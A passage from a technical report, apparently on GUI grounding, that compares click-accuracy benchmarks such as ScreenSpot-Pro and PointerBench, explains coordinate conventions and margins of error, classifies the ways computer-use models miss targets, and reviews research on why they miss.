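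The coordinate convention can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. Sacco and colleagues ran each specialist grounding model with its native prompt and answer format, but told the general-purpose models to answer in pixels of the 1024 by 768 screenshot. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on its usual 0 to 1000 grid and scored 3.1%. When the researchers converted its answers to pixels, its score rose to 78.1%, in the range of the leading models. The same conversion raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%.

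The unconverted answers scored so badly because the scorer treated grid positions as pixels, a mistake that can also happen in a harness. On this screenshot, that puts a click meant for the centre 116 pixels too low. Near the top of the screen, a click is only about 5 pixels too low, since a target 15 pixels down is at about 20 on the grid, so a few toolbar clicks probably still landed.

The 3.1% score is useful to developers because it shows that the model ignores a request to change its coordinate system. The 78.1% score is a better estimate of how well a finished product would click, because a harness written for Gemini converts the grid anyway.

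Evaluators use different conventions. EvalScope's *ScreenSpot-Pro*, the documentation for a public testing tool, specifies the full-resolution screenshot, an English instruction and a single point with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues accepted each model's own format and converted it, so a model that has learned to answer in pixels could lose points under EvalScope's rule but not under theirs.

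A model can also fail whole groups of items because of its output format. In PointerBench-Text, 134 of the 500 tasks ask for a box around a passage of text. The box must cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the box's area must lie on the target. Specialist models that output only points score 0 on all 134. One such model, the 32-billion-parameter GTA1-32B, scores 29.6% on the full suite, but about 40% on the 366 tasks that ask for a point.

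Even the list of items can differ between papers. Li and colleagues describe 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, while *GUI-Libra* gives 1,555. If a model got all 26 missing items wrong, its score would rise from 85.0% on the full set to 86.4% on the shorter one.

Evaluators also treat repeated attempts differently. The official leaderboard uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each item gets one answer that would barely change on a rerun. Anthropic lets Claude reason at its maximum effort setting and averages five runs. OpenAI reports the highest score a model achieves at any effort level, which tends to favour lucky runs.

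OpenAI's announcement lists its 92.7% beside 87.3% for Claude Fable 5. According to a footnote, the Claude score comes from Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and the number matches Anthropic's. OpenAI is therefore probably comparing its own measurement of one model with Anthropic's measurement of another. The 5.4-point gap is too large to come from the averaging rule alone, but the image sizes and prompts may well have differed too.

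Laboratories seldom publish everything needed to rerun a test: the prompt, the coordinate convention, the image size, the amount of reasoning and any zoom tool. A developer who runs ScreenSpot-Pro through a public API and gets a much lower score than the advertised one can't easily tell whether the laboratory used a favourable set-up or the rerun converted coordinates incorrectly. *GroundAnything* draws no conclusions about a model's GUI ability where its own prompts or protocol were uncertain, which is a sensible rule for anyone comparing scores from different sources. Scores that one evaluator measured with one program, in each model's native coordinates, are more trustworthy than scores collected from launch announcements.

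### How large a lead has to be

Even a perfectly controlled comparison rests on a limited number of items. If a model's accuracy is p on N items, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

A model that scores 85% on 1,581 items has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,581) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points in either direction. Its accuracy on other items of the same kind could plausibly be between 83.2% and 86.8%. For a score of 92.7%, the margin is 1.3 points.

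Each model's score has a margin of error, so the gap between two models is less certain than either score. Around 85%, a lead on ScreenSpot-Pro has to be about 2.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-6 Astra's 5.4-point lead over Mythos 5 is well above that, though the comparison may have other problems. The half-point difference between OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra and the one in *GroundAnything* could easily be due to chance.

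The formula is too cautious in one way, because both models answered the same 1,581 items. Only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Suppose model A beats model B by 24 items, or 1.5 points. If there are 60 such items, A is right on 42 and B on 18, which would rarely happen by chance. If there are 300, A is right on 162 and B on 138, which could easily be luck. A rough test is whether the lead exceeds twice the square root of the number of these items, which is about 15 in the first case and 35 in the second. The test requires each model's results item by item, but a launch announcement gives only the totals.

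In another way, the formula overstates the precision of the score, because it treats the items as independent. ScreenSpot-Pro has 93 items from MATLAB alone. If a model doesn't know what the MATLAB toolbar icons mean, it may miss many of them, so these items carry less information than 93 from different programs. Averaging several runs, as Anthropic does, reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of items.

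Scores for parts of a benchmark are much less certain, since a score for a single application usually rests on 50 to 80 items. *GroundAnything* reports that its method raised accuracy on icons in computer-aided design (CAD) software from 48.44% to 71.88%. ScreenSpot-Pro contains only 64 such icons, so the 23-point gain amounts to 15 more icons, and the margin of error on the higher figure is about 11 points.

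Sampling error also affects the smaller benchmarks. The margin of error is about 3.2 points for a score of 81% on OSWorld-G's 564 items, and about 3.4 points for a score of 82% on each PointerBench suite. On PointerBench-Pro, Claude Fable 5 scores 82.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 82.0% and Claude Opus 5 81.2%, but a different set of 500 items could reverse this ranking.

Wrong labels also matter more as scores approach 100%. ScreenSpot needed a second version to correct its labels. If 2% of a benchmark's boxes were wrong, a perfect model would score about 98%, and the missing 2 points would look like clicking errors. The work described here includes no estimate of ScreenSpot-Pro's label error rate, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-6 Astra's roughly 115 recorded misses were clicking errors.

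### Whether ScreenSpot-Pro's screens are realistic

Much of ScreenSpot-Pro's difficulty comes from its screenshots, some of which look unlike anything a well-built harness would send to a model. Li and colleagues turned off monitor scaling, so controls on a 4K screen appear at their smallest size. Many 4K monitor owners set scaling to 150% or 200%, and at 200% a 16-pixel icon is 32 pixels wide.

When an expert had two monitors, the researchers captured both in one image. About 15% of the screenshots measure 3840 by 1080 or 5120 by 1440, the shape of two ordinary widescreen monitors side by side. A Claude model with the older limits receives either size as 1568 by 441. The resized image uses only 896 of the 1,568 tokens allowed, because its long edge reaches the limit first. A 16-pixel icon shrinks to 6.5 pixels in the 3840-pixel-wide screenshots and to 5 in the 5120-pixel-wide ones.

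A harness could capture each monitor separately and avoid most of that loss, and one that runs software on its own virtual display could set the resolution to 1280 by 720. A ScreenSpot-Pro score probably understates the click accuracy of a product built that way.

The benchmark's choice is still reasonable. Most of its resolutions are common ones. More than half of the screenshots have the standard 16:9 shape at 2560 by 1440 or above, and nearly a fifth match the built-in displays of Apple laptops. The screenshots record what experienced people had on their screens while they worked, including reference documents and extra windows, and a model that operates a user's own computer has to cope with the same clutter. The easier images in ScreenSpot-V2 also leave less room to measure improvement, since a model that scores 76% on ScreenSpot-Pro already scores above 95% there.

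Sacco and colleagues instead fixed every image in PointerBench at 1024 by 768. They wanted to test precision within a single control separately from image size, and they argue that higher resolutions shrink each target relative to the screen and make models reason for much longer. Their text suite shows that a test can be difficult without large screenshots.

The gap between two models can depend on the test. Without tools, Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 10.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. On PointerBench-Pro, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, leads Sol by only 0.4. The difference may come from screen size, the choice of applications, or the separate set-ups behind the ScreenSpot-Pro figures. PointerBench-Pro is more informative for a developer who controls the display, and ScreenSpot-Pro for one whose product has to work on customers' own monitors.

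## Sorting the misses by kind

GPT-6 Astra's roughly 115 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro all score zero, but the right fix depends on the cause. A developer might need to correct a harness that doesn't multiply the coordinates by 1.5, or use a better model if the current one mistakes Reset for Apply. The developer has to look at individual misses before choosing a fix.

### Logging and drawing every click

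The debugging code in Anthropic's documentation logs the type of each action, its parameters and its result. That isn't enough for clicks, since the result is nearly always "OK". The log should also hold the screenshot exactly as the harness sent it, the point where the harness actually clicked, and whatever the model wrote before it acted. A developer can then examine each miss in four steps:

1. Draw the model's click point on the screenshot it saw. If the model bundled several clicks into one reply, it chose them all from the same screenshot, so they all belong on that image.
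2. Draw the target box by hand, around the control that the task called for. In a live task, no annotator has done this in advance.
3. If the point is inside the box, check whether the harness converted it correctly. If it did, the screen may have changed between the screenshot and the click. The click may also have worked, with the next screenshot coming too early to show it. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click to give the program time to respond.
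4. If the point is outside the box, look at what lies under it and read what the model wrote about its intention.

Most misses then fall into one of five classes:

- A constant offset pushes every click in the same direction. If the distance grows away from the top left corner, the harness has left out a scale factor. If the distance is the same everywhere, the harness has more likely left out a fixed shift, such as the position of a browser window when the screenshot shows only that window. Two clicks at opposite ends of the screen are enough to tell these apart.
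- A near miss lands close to the target box but outside it.
- A wrong-element click lands on another control.
- A click on background lands on empty space, where usually nothing happens.
- A correct click on a wrongly chosen goal lands on the control the model intended, but the task called for a different one.

A click can be both a near miss and a wrong-element click. On a crowded toolbar, a click 15 pixels off probably lands on the next icon.

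Fifty misses are enough to find the most common kind. If half of them are wrong-element clicks, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the less common kinds.

### What ten open models hit when they missed

In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted misses on a much larger scale. They ran ten open models on 16,164 items, which gave 161,640 predictions. The items came from five datasets: ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI L2, UI-Vision, OSWorld-G (without its refusal items) and Click100K, a collection of training data for grounding models that supplied 5,000 of the items.

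There were too many clicks to inspect by hand, so the researchers used OmniParser-v2, a program that detects icons and text in a screenshot and draws a box around each. They counted a miss inside one of these boxes as a click on an element, and any other miss as a click on background. They also classed a miss as near if it fell inside a rectangle with the same centre as the target and three times its width and height, and far otherwise. For the 80 by 28 pixel Save button from the first section, that rectangle is 240 by 84 pixels.

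About 74% to 88% of the misses, depending on the dataset, landed on an element other than the target. For single models on single datasets, the share ranged from 64% to 95%. To see whether chance could explain this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of the area outside the target was covered by detected elements. Random clicks there would have hit an element only 23% to 39% of the time.

That baseline is weak, however. A model trained on examples of clicks has learned that people click on controls, so it will probably choose a control over blank space even when it can't locate the target. The high share of element clicks therefore doesn't prove that the models confuse one control with another.

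Agreement between models is better evidence of confusion. When at least two models missed the same item, two or more of them chose the same distractor in 55% to 79% of cases. When at least five missed, five or more chose the same distractor in 13% to 28%. Independent guesses on a screen with dozens of controls would be unlikely to agree that often, so some distractors must look like plausible answers to the instruction. But some of the agreement may come from a shared base model. Two of the ten models, GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both derive from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026, *GUI-Perturbed*).

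Far clicks on other elements were the largest group for every model on every dataset. This suggests that imprecise pointing isn't the main problem, but "far" is relative to the target's size. For a 16-pixel icon, the near rectangle extends only 24 pixels from the centre, so a click two icons away on the toolbar counts as far.

Misses were also much denser close to the target. Zhang and colleagues compared misses per unit of screen area inside and outside the rectangle around the target. For example, if 5% of misses fall inside a rectangle that covers 1% of the screen, the ratio is (0.05 / 0.01) / (0.95 / 0.99), or about 5.2. For rectangles two to five times the target's size, the ratio was at least 2.7 for every model and dataset. The models often clicked in roughly the right place, even though most of their misses were elsewhere.

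### Accuracy and harmful misses

Point-in-box accuracy doesn't measure how much harm a miss could do, and Zhang and colleagues found that a more accurate model can click wrong elements more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B hit 54.8% of targets and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 49.7%, but GUI-Libra-8B clicked a wrong element on 38.2% of items, compared with 33.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. About a third of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's misses landed on background, compared with about 15% of GUI-Libra-8B's. Across nine of the models, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro had almost no correlation with the rate of wrong-element clicks (−0.12), but on MMBench-GUI L2 and OSWorld-G, the more accurate models clicked fewer wrong elements.

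The count of wrong elements can include harmless clicks. OmniParser-v2 draws boxes around text as well as icons, so a click on a heading or a line of a document can count as a wrong element even if it does nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a common case in which a model clicks the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it. On many web pages, that click still puts the cursor in the right field.

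### How far the findings can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues checked their automatic sorting in three ways:

- Two annotators inspected the detected boxes on 100 screenshots. On 87 of them, at most 5% of the elements were false detections. The annotators didn't count elements that the program had missed, and a click on one of those would have gone down as background.
- The annotators also reviewed 100 clicks that the program had classed as off target, and confirmed 92.
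- Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 500 wrong-element clicks. In 94% of them, it judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction.

In the remaining 6%, the label may have been wrong, both elements may have been acceptable, or neither may have been. Most of the models clicked a wrong element on 33% to 44% of ScreenSpot-Pro items. If 6% of those items were similarly doubtful, about 2% of the benchmark's items would have questionable labels, which could explain a noticeable part of GPT-6 Astra's misses.

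The study's main limitation is that all ten models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, making them far smaller than the leading commercial models. Nine of them score between 44% and 55% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The results don't show whether a model that scores above 90% would still click the same distractors, or would avoid the easy confusions and miss only tiny targets.

*GUI-Primitives* sorts the clicks of some larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Each item has a target and one designated distractor, such as the control that would be correct if the instruction had said "right" instead of "left". Across 19 models, predicted clicks fell outside both on 60% to 92% of items.

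This is consistent with the finding that most misses hit other elements, because a click on any third control also counts as outside both boxes. On real desktop screenshots, 96% of predictions fell outside both. That figure is so high that coordinate errors may explain part of it, and the paper reports such anomalies for some models.

### Why the order of the tests matters

*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on software for viewing and analysing medical images. Its 216 tasks cover ten programs and take two or three clicks each. Scoring of a task stops at the first miss, so each task contributes at most one miss. The researchers applied a series of tests to each miss and gave it the first label that fitted. The table shows the tests in order, with the results for GPT-5 and for Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zhang and colleagues also studied.

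| Class | Test | GPT-5 misses | Qwen3-VL-8B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | The answer contains no readable coordinates | 0 | 21 |
| Small target | The target covers less than 0.04% of the screen | 27 | 18 |
| Near miss | The click is inside an enlarged target box, or its distance from the centre is under about 3% of the screen's diagonal | 3 | 6 |
| Edge bias | The click is within 5% of an edge of the screen | 13 | 16 |
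| Toolbar confusion | The click is in the top 12% of the screen | 97 | 40 |
| Far miss | Everything else | 67 | 35 |

The order in which the labels are applied affects the counts. Any miss on a small target gets the label "small target", even if the click landed on the other side of the screen. The near-miss row therefore leaves out every near miss on a small target, where near misses are probably most common.

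A click within 54 pixels of the top of a 1920 by 1080 screen counts as edge bias, although the menu bar is usually there. "Toolbar confusion" covers only clicks between 54 and about 130 pixels from the top, whether or not they hit a toolbar button. These classes are based on where models click, so they don't show whether a model chose the wrong control.

Nearly half of GPT-5's misses were in the toolbar class, and image scaling may be part of the reason. Shakeel and colleagues sent the screenshots at full resolution and asked GPT-5 for pixel coordinates. *GUI-Primitives* found that commercial providers shrink large screenshots. If OpenAI's servers did so here, GPT-5 may have given coordinates for the smaller image. Some clicks meant for the upper part of the window would then have landed in the toolbar strip. Drawing the points on the image GPT-5 received would show whether this happened.

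### Separating grounding errors from planning errors

To tell the two apart, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, rely on what the model wrote. They count a miss as a grounding error only if the model's reasoning named the same target as the correct answer. Otherwise, they put it down to one of three other failures:

- In a cognitive failure, the model misunderstands the goal or the next step.
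- In a visual state misunderstanding, it misreads the screen, for example by believing that a closed dialog is open.
- In hidden operation blindness, it fails to find a command that isn't visible, such as one inside a menu.

The rule would help classify the miss in the PowerPoint task from the first section, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked the bullets button although the user wanted numbers. The miss would be a grounding error if the model had written that it would click the numbering button, and a cognitive failure if it had written that the user wanted bullets.

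Choi and colleagues applied the rule to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, using an AI judge to read the record of each task. On OSWorld, 27.5% of tasks contained a grounding error and 82.6% contained a cognitive failure. On WebForge, a set of browser tasks, 70% contained a grounding error, which the researchers attribute to dense pages with many small targets. They used only 50 WebForge tasks, and the model completed one.

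The judge counted each kind of failure at most once per task, so these percentages aren't click error rates. One task could have several kinds of failure. In one OSWorld task, the model had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It reached the right dialog, missed the Play button (a grounding error) and then assumed that it had finished (a cognitive error).

Grounding errors defined this way aren't always near misses. Wang and colleagues identified two kinds of failure in three open 7-billion-parameter models on web pages. In a "click region error", which better precision might fix, the model finds the right element but clicks the wrong part of it or just outside it. In a "location hallucination", the model names the right element but gives coordinates that have nothing to do with it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each occurs.

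The rule works only if the model writes down its intention before it clicks, so with recent Claude models a developer has to turn on reasoning summaries before the run.

### Matching the classes to causes

Anthropic's troubleshooting table starts from symptoms that a developer can see in the drawings:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks are consistently offset in one direction | The harness applies screenshot coordinates to a display of another size | Scale the coordinates, and allow for the factor of two on Retina displays |
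| Clicks land in the right area but miss | The target is very small, shrinking removed detail, or the image has the wrong proportions | Let the model zoom in, capture a smaller region, or keep the proportions |
| The model clicks the wrong element entirely | The instruction is ambiguous, or similar elements are nearby | Describe the position ("the blue Submit button in the bottom-right"), or use smaller steps |
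| Accuracy is consistently poor | The resolution is too low | Start from 1280 by 720 |

The table is a good first guide, but each row lists only the most common causes. Ambiguous instructions are probably a more common cause in live use than in benchmarks, where annotators have removed most ambiguous items. The table also has no row for cases where the model chooses the wrong goal but clicks accurately, which a developer could easily mistake for the third symptom.

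### Four misses on one button

Suppose a settings dialog on a 2560 by 1440 screen has a 40 by 20 pixel Apply button, which runs from x = 1200 to 1240 and from y = 600 to 620. A Reset button of the same size begins 10 pixels to its right, and a Cancel button is centred at (1400, 610). The harness sends the screenshot at 1280 by 720, so it must double the coordinates the model returns. In the screenshot, Apply is only 20 by 10 pixels, centred at (610, 305).

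The task is to apply the new settings. Four test runs miss the button:

| Run | Point the model returned | Where the click landed | What the model wrote | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (610, 313) | (1220, 626) | "Click Apply" | Near miss, on background |
| B | (635, 305) | (1270, 610) | "Click Apply" | Wrong-element click |
| C | (610, 305) | (610, 305) | "Click Apply" | Offset from a missing scale factor |
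| D | (700, 305) | (1400, 610) | "Close the dialog with Cancel" | Correct click on a wrongly chosen goal |

Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a click counts as near here if it lands between x = 1160 and 1280 and between y = 580 and 640. Run A's click landed inside that rectangle, 6 pixels below the button. That distance was only 3 pixels in the screenshot, so a sharper image of the dialog is the obvious thing to try.

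Run B's click also landed inside the rectangle, but it hit the middle of Reset and may have erased the user's settings. The model named Apply as its target, so this is a grounding error under the rule of Choi and colleagues. A sharper image may help here too, since the two buttons are only 5 pixels apart in the screenshot.

In run C, the model returned the exact centre of Apply, but a new version of the harness failed to double the coordinates. Someone who looked only at the real screen would see a click hundreds of pixels from the target and might blame the model. The drawing on the screenshot shows that the model chose the right point.

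In run D the model also clicked the wrong button, so a program that sorts clicks by position would label both B and D as clicks on another element. But in D the model meant to click Cancel and hit its centre. A larger screenshot would not help, so the developer should check the instruction and the model's plan.

All four clicks would count as small-target misses in Shakeel and colleagues' tests, because the button covers only about 0.02% of the screen.

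## Why models miss with a correctly prepared image

Models can misclick even when the harness sends a sharp screenshot and converts every coordinate correctly. These remaining grounding errors come from the model itself, and the evidence about their causes is uneven. Controlled experiments show that accuracy falls when targets are small or partly covered, or when instructions describe a target by its position, but most of these experiments used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The idea that writing a position as digits causes errors is mostly inference. For the leading commercial models, there are scores on difficult targets and some findings from Anthropic's own tests, but few experiments that isolate a single cause.

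### Targets smaller than an image patch

Each visual token is a list of numbers that has to represent everything in one patch of the image. For Claude, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels. The 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen is about 11 pixels wide in the image that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models receive, so it fills about a seventh of one patch, compared with about a twentieth on older Claude models. The same token also has to represent whatever surrounds the checkbox.

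A model can still place a click more finely than one patch, because a token can also record where inside the patch an edge lies. PointerBench's screenshots are small enough for Claude to receive at full size. In the spreadsheet suite, Sacco and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 hit 78.1% of row-resize handles, the thin strips that a user drags to change a row's height. A strip three pixels high covers about a tenth of a patch's height, so a model that could only narrow the strip down to the right patch would miss it about nine times in ten.

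In running text, models click less accurately on single characters and cursor positions than on whole words. Fable 5 hit 90.2% of words, 70.4% of single characters and 64.7% of cursor positions. GPT-5.6 Sol hit 76.8%, 48.1% and 51.9%. When the cursor had to go directly before, after or between words, no leading model got above 50%.

Anthropic described a similar pattern in its May 2026 advice, without giving figures. It said that clicks on buttons, input fields and standard menu items are reliable at every resolution it recommends, but that checkboxes, system tray icons, dropdown arrows and the small buttons that expand a tree view are harder.

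The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives accuracy by target size for a family of computer-use models in three sizes. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the smallest model, Nano (9 billion parameters), hit 72.9% of all targets but only 53.4% of those less than 16 pixels wide or tall in the original screenshot. The largest, Pro, hit 93.3% of all targets and 92.1% of these small ones. Mini, the middle model, trailed Pro by nearly 7 points on the small targets but by only 1.2 points on targets at least 32 pixels wide and tall.

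Target size therefore explains many of a small model's misses but far fewer of a strong model's. The narrow group also includes long rows of text less than 16 pixels high, which are easier to hit than tiny square icons, so Pro's accuracy on tiny icons alone may well be lower than 92.1%.

Larger models improve unevenly across target sizes. *Seg2Click* (2026), a paper about a model that marks the pixels to click instead of writing coordinates, sorts ScreenSpot-Pro's targets by their share of the screen. When the underlying model grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 14 points on the 259 smallest targets, 12 points on the 1,062 in the middle group and 5 points on the 260 largest. Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 21 hits in the middle group but lost 6 among the smallest targets and 9 among the largest, though changes that small may be due to chance.

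Older benchmarks hid much of this problem. *V2P* (2026), a paper on sharpening a model's attention to the target, notes that most targets in ScreenSpot-V2 are larger than nine patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A model that locates a target only roughly will often still click inside one that large. On targets of one to four patches, V2P's model beat GUI-Actor, an earlier model that selects patches directly, by 10 points.

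### What happens when the same target gets bigger

Comparisons between small and large targets can mislead, because small targets also tend to be icons in crowded professional software. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead varied the size of the same target by cropping each screenshot around the correct answer, keeping between about 3% and half of its area. They then asked open models to find the target again. The comparison covers about 34,900 model-item combinations from five benchmarks.

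Cropping to a suitable size turned 24.1% of the full-screen misses into hits and only 1.3% of the hits into misses. At the loosest crop that corrected a miss, the target filled a median of 0.32% of the view. An average ScreenSpot-Pro target fills 0.07% of the screen, so it would have to appear a little more than twice as wide and twice as tall to match that median.

Accuracy generally peaked when the crop kept between 6% and 25% of the screen, and fell once the target filled more than about 5% of the cropped view. Cropping mostly lowered accuracy on targets that already filled more than 2% of the full screen. The researchers attribute these declines to lost context, since a crop that shows only a text field may cut off the label that identifies it.

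The researchers placed each crop using the correct answer, so the target usually sat in the middle of the view. A model that tends to click near the middle would have hit the target more often as a result. This is probably not the main explanation, since the tightest crops would then have been the easiest, and they weren't.

Cropping makes the target larger relative to the view, but it also removes other controls the model could click by mistake. To test the effect of surroundings alone, Liu and colleagues left the target's screenshot unchanged and placed one or three unrelated screenshots beside it, and accuracy fell for most models. The experiments show that enlarging the target relative to the view prevents many misses, but not how much of the gain comes from finer detail and how much from having fewer places to look. Patches are a good explanation for the gain from finer detail, but the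 crop experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

### Icons the model can't interpret

Some misses stem more from not knowing what to look for than from not seeing the target. Sacco and colleagues found that icons made up 38.0% of the items but 57.3% of the failures in PointerBench's professional software suite. Liu and colleagues measured larger gaps between text and icons on ScreenSpot-Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters hit 82.4% of text targets and 50.2% of icons, and the 4-billion version hit 64.8% and 25.3%.

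Models miss icons more often than text controls, partly because icons are often smaller. A model can also follow the instruction "click Export" to a button labeled "Export" by matching the words, while an unlabeled icon requires knowledge of what the picture means in that program.

To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues kept the screenshots unchanged and rewrote the instructions. GPT-5.2 saw each target marked on the screen and wrote descriptions of it, which the researchers then gave to seven open models. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was:

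| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% |
| With the target's appearance | 65.4% |
| With its position relative to neighbouring controls | 62.6% |
| With both | 69.1% |
| With both, plus its function and the user's goal | 69.9% |

Describing a target by both its appearance and its position eliminated about a quarter of the misses, even though the image was the same. The models could evidently see those targets well enough to click them. Describing only what a control does barely helped, and describing only the user's goal lowered accuracy.

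Vague attributes didn't help much either. When a program added labels derived from the correct answer, such as "small", "blue" or "square", they made no difference or lowered accuracy for several models. A toolbar may have thirty small square icons, so these words don't single one out. When an instruction said only to click the correct element, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%, and a larger model did hardly better than a smaller one.

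This is strong evidence for the small models in the test. Leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 know far more about software, so they may fail for a different reason. The PointerBench figure doesn't show whether they do, because it combines the failures of several models.

### Writing a position as digits

Most models write a click point as ordinary text. The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), on training models to locate controls, explains that most language models split numbers into single digits, so the x coordinate 1432 becomes the four tokens "1", "4", "3" and "2". An error in the last digit moves the click by a few pixels, while an error in the first digit moves it by at least a thousand. First-digit errors could explain some clicks that land far from the target, but the researchers cited here don't count how many misses arise this way.

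The model also has to work out the digits of a pixel coordinate from a positional embedding, which encodes the row and column of an image patch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, point out that this embedding is the model's only source for a patch's location, because a visual token doesn't contain its pixel coordinates. With 28-pixel patches, x = 1432 lies four pixels into column 51 (counting from zero), because 51 × 28 + 4 = 1432. The model isn't given this formula, so it has to learn the conversion from examples. If its training screenshots were mostly 1920 pixels wide, it has seldom had to write an x coordinate of 3000, and the researchers argue that this is why accuracy suffers on wider screens.

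One test of this idea gave models explicit reference points called RULER tokens, which are placed before the image. Each token shares its positional signal with a certain row or column of patches, and its text is the pixel coordinate where that row or column begins. There is a token for every eighth patch, so if patches are 28 pixels wide, the tokens read 0, 224, 448 and so on up to the width of the screen. To write 1432, the model can find the token for 1344 and add 88. The amount it has to add stays below 224 on a screen of any size.

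The gains were consistent but small. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, produced a score of 34.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro without the markers and 37.2% with them. A second model, which the researchers assembled and trained themselves, rose from 29.4% to 32.1%. On ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-V2, whose images are smaller, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.1 points. (The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement, from 31.1% to 37.2%, but the lower figure belongs to a different model, UGround.)

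A gain of 2.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro is about 41 items, which alone could be chance. But all six comparisons went in the same direction, so the markers probably help a little. They removed only about 4% of the fine-tuned model's misses, so converting position to digits was not the main reason this model missed, unless the markers correct only a small part of that problem.

The largest gains came on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark with the highest resolutions, as expected if accuracy falls at unfamiliar resolutions. But ScreenSpot-Pro also has smaller targets than the other two benchmarks, and it shows desktop programs instead of the websites the models trained on. The resolution explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of resolution from those other differences.

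The same researchers found a flaw in the positional signal. Many models encode position m by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle m · θ, with a different θ for each pair. Large values of θ change the signal a lot from one patch to the next, which helps the model tell neighbours apart, while small values help with long distances. Qwen2.5-VL gives the vertical direction the middle values and the horizontal direction only the smallest. Spreading the values evenly changed the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 29.2% to 29.4%, a difference of about three items, which is not a measurable gain. Alibaba independently adopted a nearly identical design for Qwen3-VL.

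Anthropic tried a simpler kind of reference, a visible grid with coordinates drawn over the screenshot, and found no reliable improvement. A drawn grid isn't equivalent to RULER tokens, since the model has to read its labels and the lines may cover small controls. Still, this is one of the few tests of the idea on commercial models, and it provides no evidence that missing reference points are what limits Claude's accuracy.

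Other developers have tried to avoid digits. Phi-Ground's developers added 1,000 new tokens to the model, one for each step of a grid, so that a single token stood for a whole coordinate. They judged the method less practical for screenshots, whose high resolution makes all 1,000 tokens necessary. Some newer models read the location directly from their image patches or choose from a fixed set of positions. *PixelOne* (2026), which describes one such model, notes that with fixed positions each step covers more pixels as the screen grows, and that precise clicks still depend on enough image detail.

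### Changed layouts and descriptions by position

Benchmarks normally show each screen in only one form. GUI-Perturbed (April 2026), by Wang and colleagues, varies the appearance of the same page and the wording of the same instruction. It contains 390 steps from archived web pages, each in four versions: the original, one with new styling and reordered buttons, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. Each target has a direct instruction that names it ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that gives its position relative to a neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The researchers checked every item by hand and discarded any with a wrong target box or an ambiguous instruction in any version.

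The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL and two models derived from it, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, all with 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
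| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Scores were 27 to 56 points lower with relational instructions than with direct ones on the same screens with the same targets, so neither the image nor the size of the target can explain the drop. UI-TARS-1.5, which had extra training on GUI tasks, scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but lower on relational ones.

The effect of zoom was smaller, but significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. It turned 485 hits into misses and 241 misses into hits. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise positions at a fixed scale, and report cases in which a model clicked whatever was now in the target's old position. But at 70% zoom, every control also has about half its former area, so part of the drop in accuracy may occur because smaller targets are harder to hit.

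Restyling the page changed 698 individual results, almost as many as zooming did (726). It turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, so average accuracy hardly changed. After a redesign, a developer could therefore see nearly the same overall score even though the model misses different buttons. Smaller text made no significant difference.

The researchers list three kinds of spatial failure. The previous section described two of them, click region errors and location hallucinations. The third kind is the spatial reasoning error, in which a model misreads a direction such as left or above. When told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", one model named the correct link but clicked one on the right. In one location hallucination, a model correctly wrote that "Notifications" was in the left sidebar, between two other entries, but gave coordinates somewhere else.

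Image detail may explain click region errors, and an error in converting a position to digits would look like a location hallucination. Wang and colleagues describe the examples but do not test their causes. They acknowledge that the set covers only web pages and one family of models, and includes no leading commercial model.

### Overlapping windows and look-alike controls

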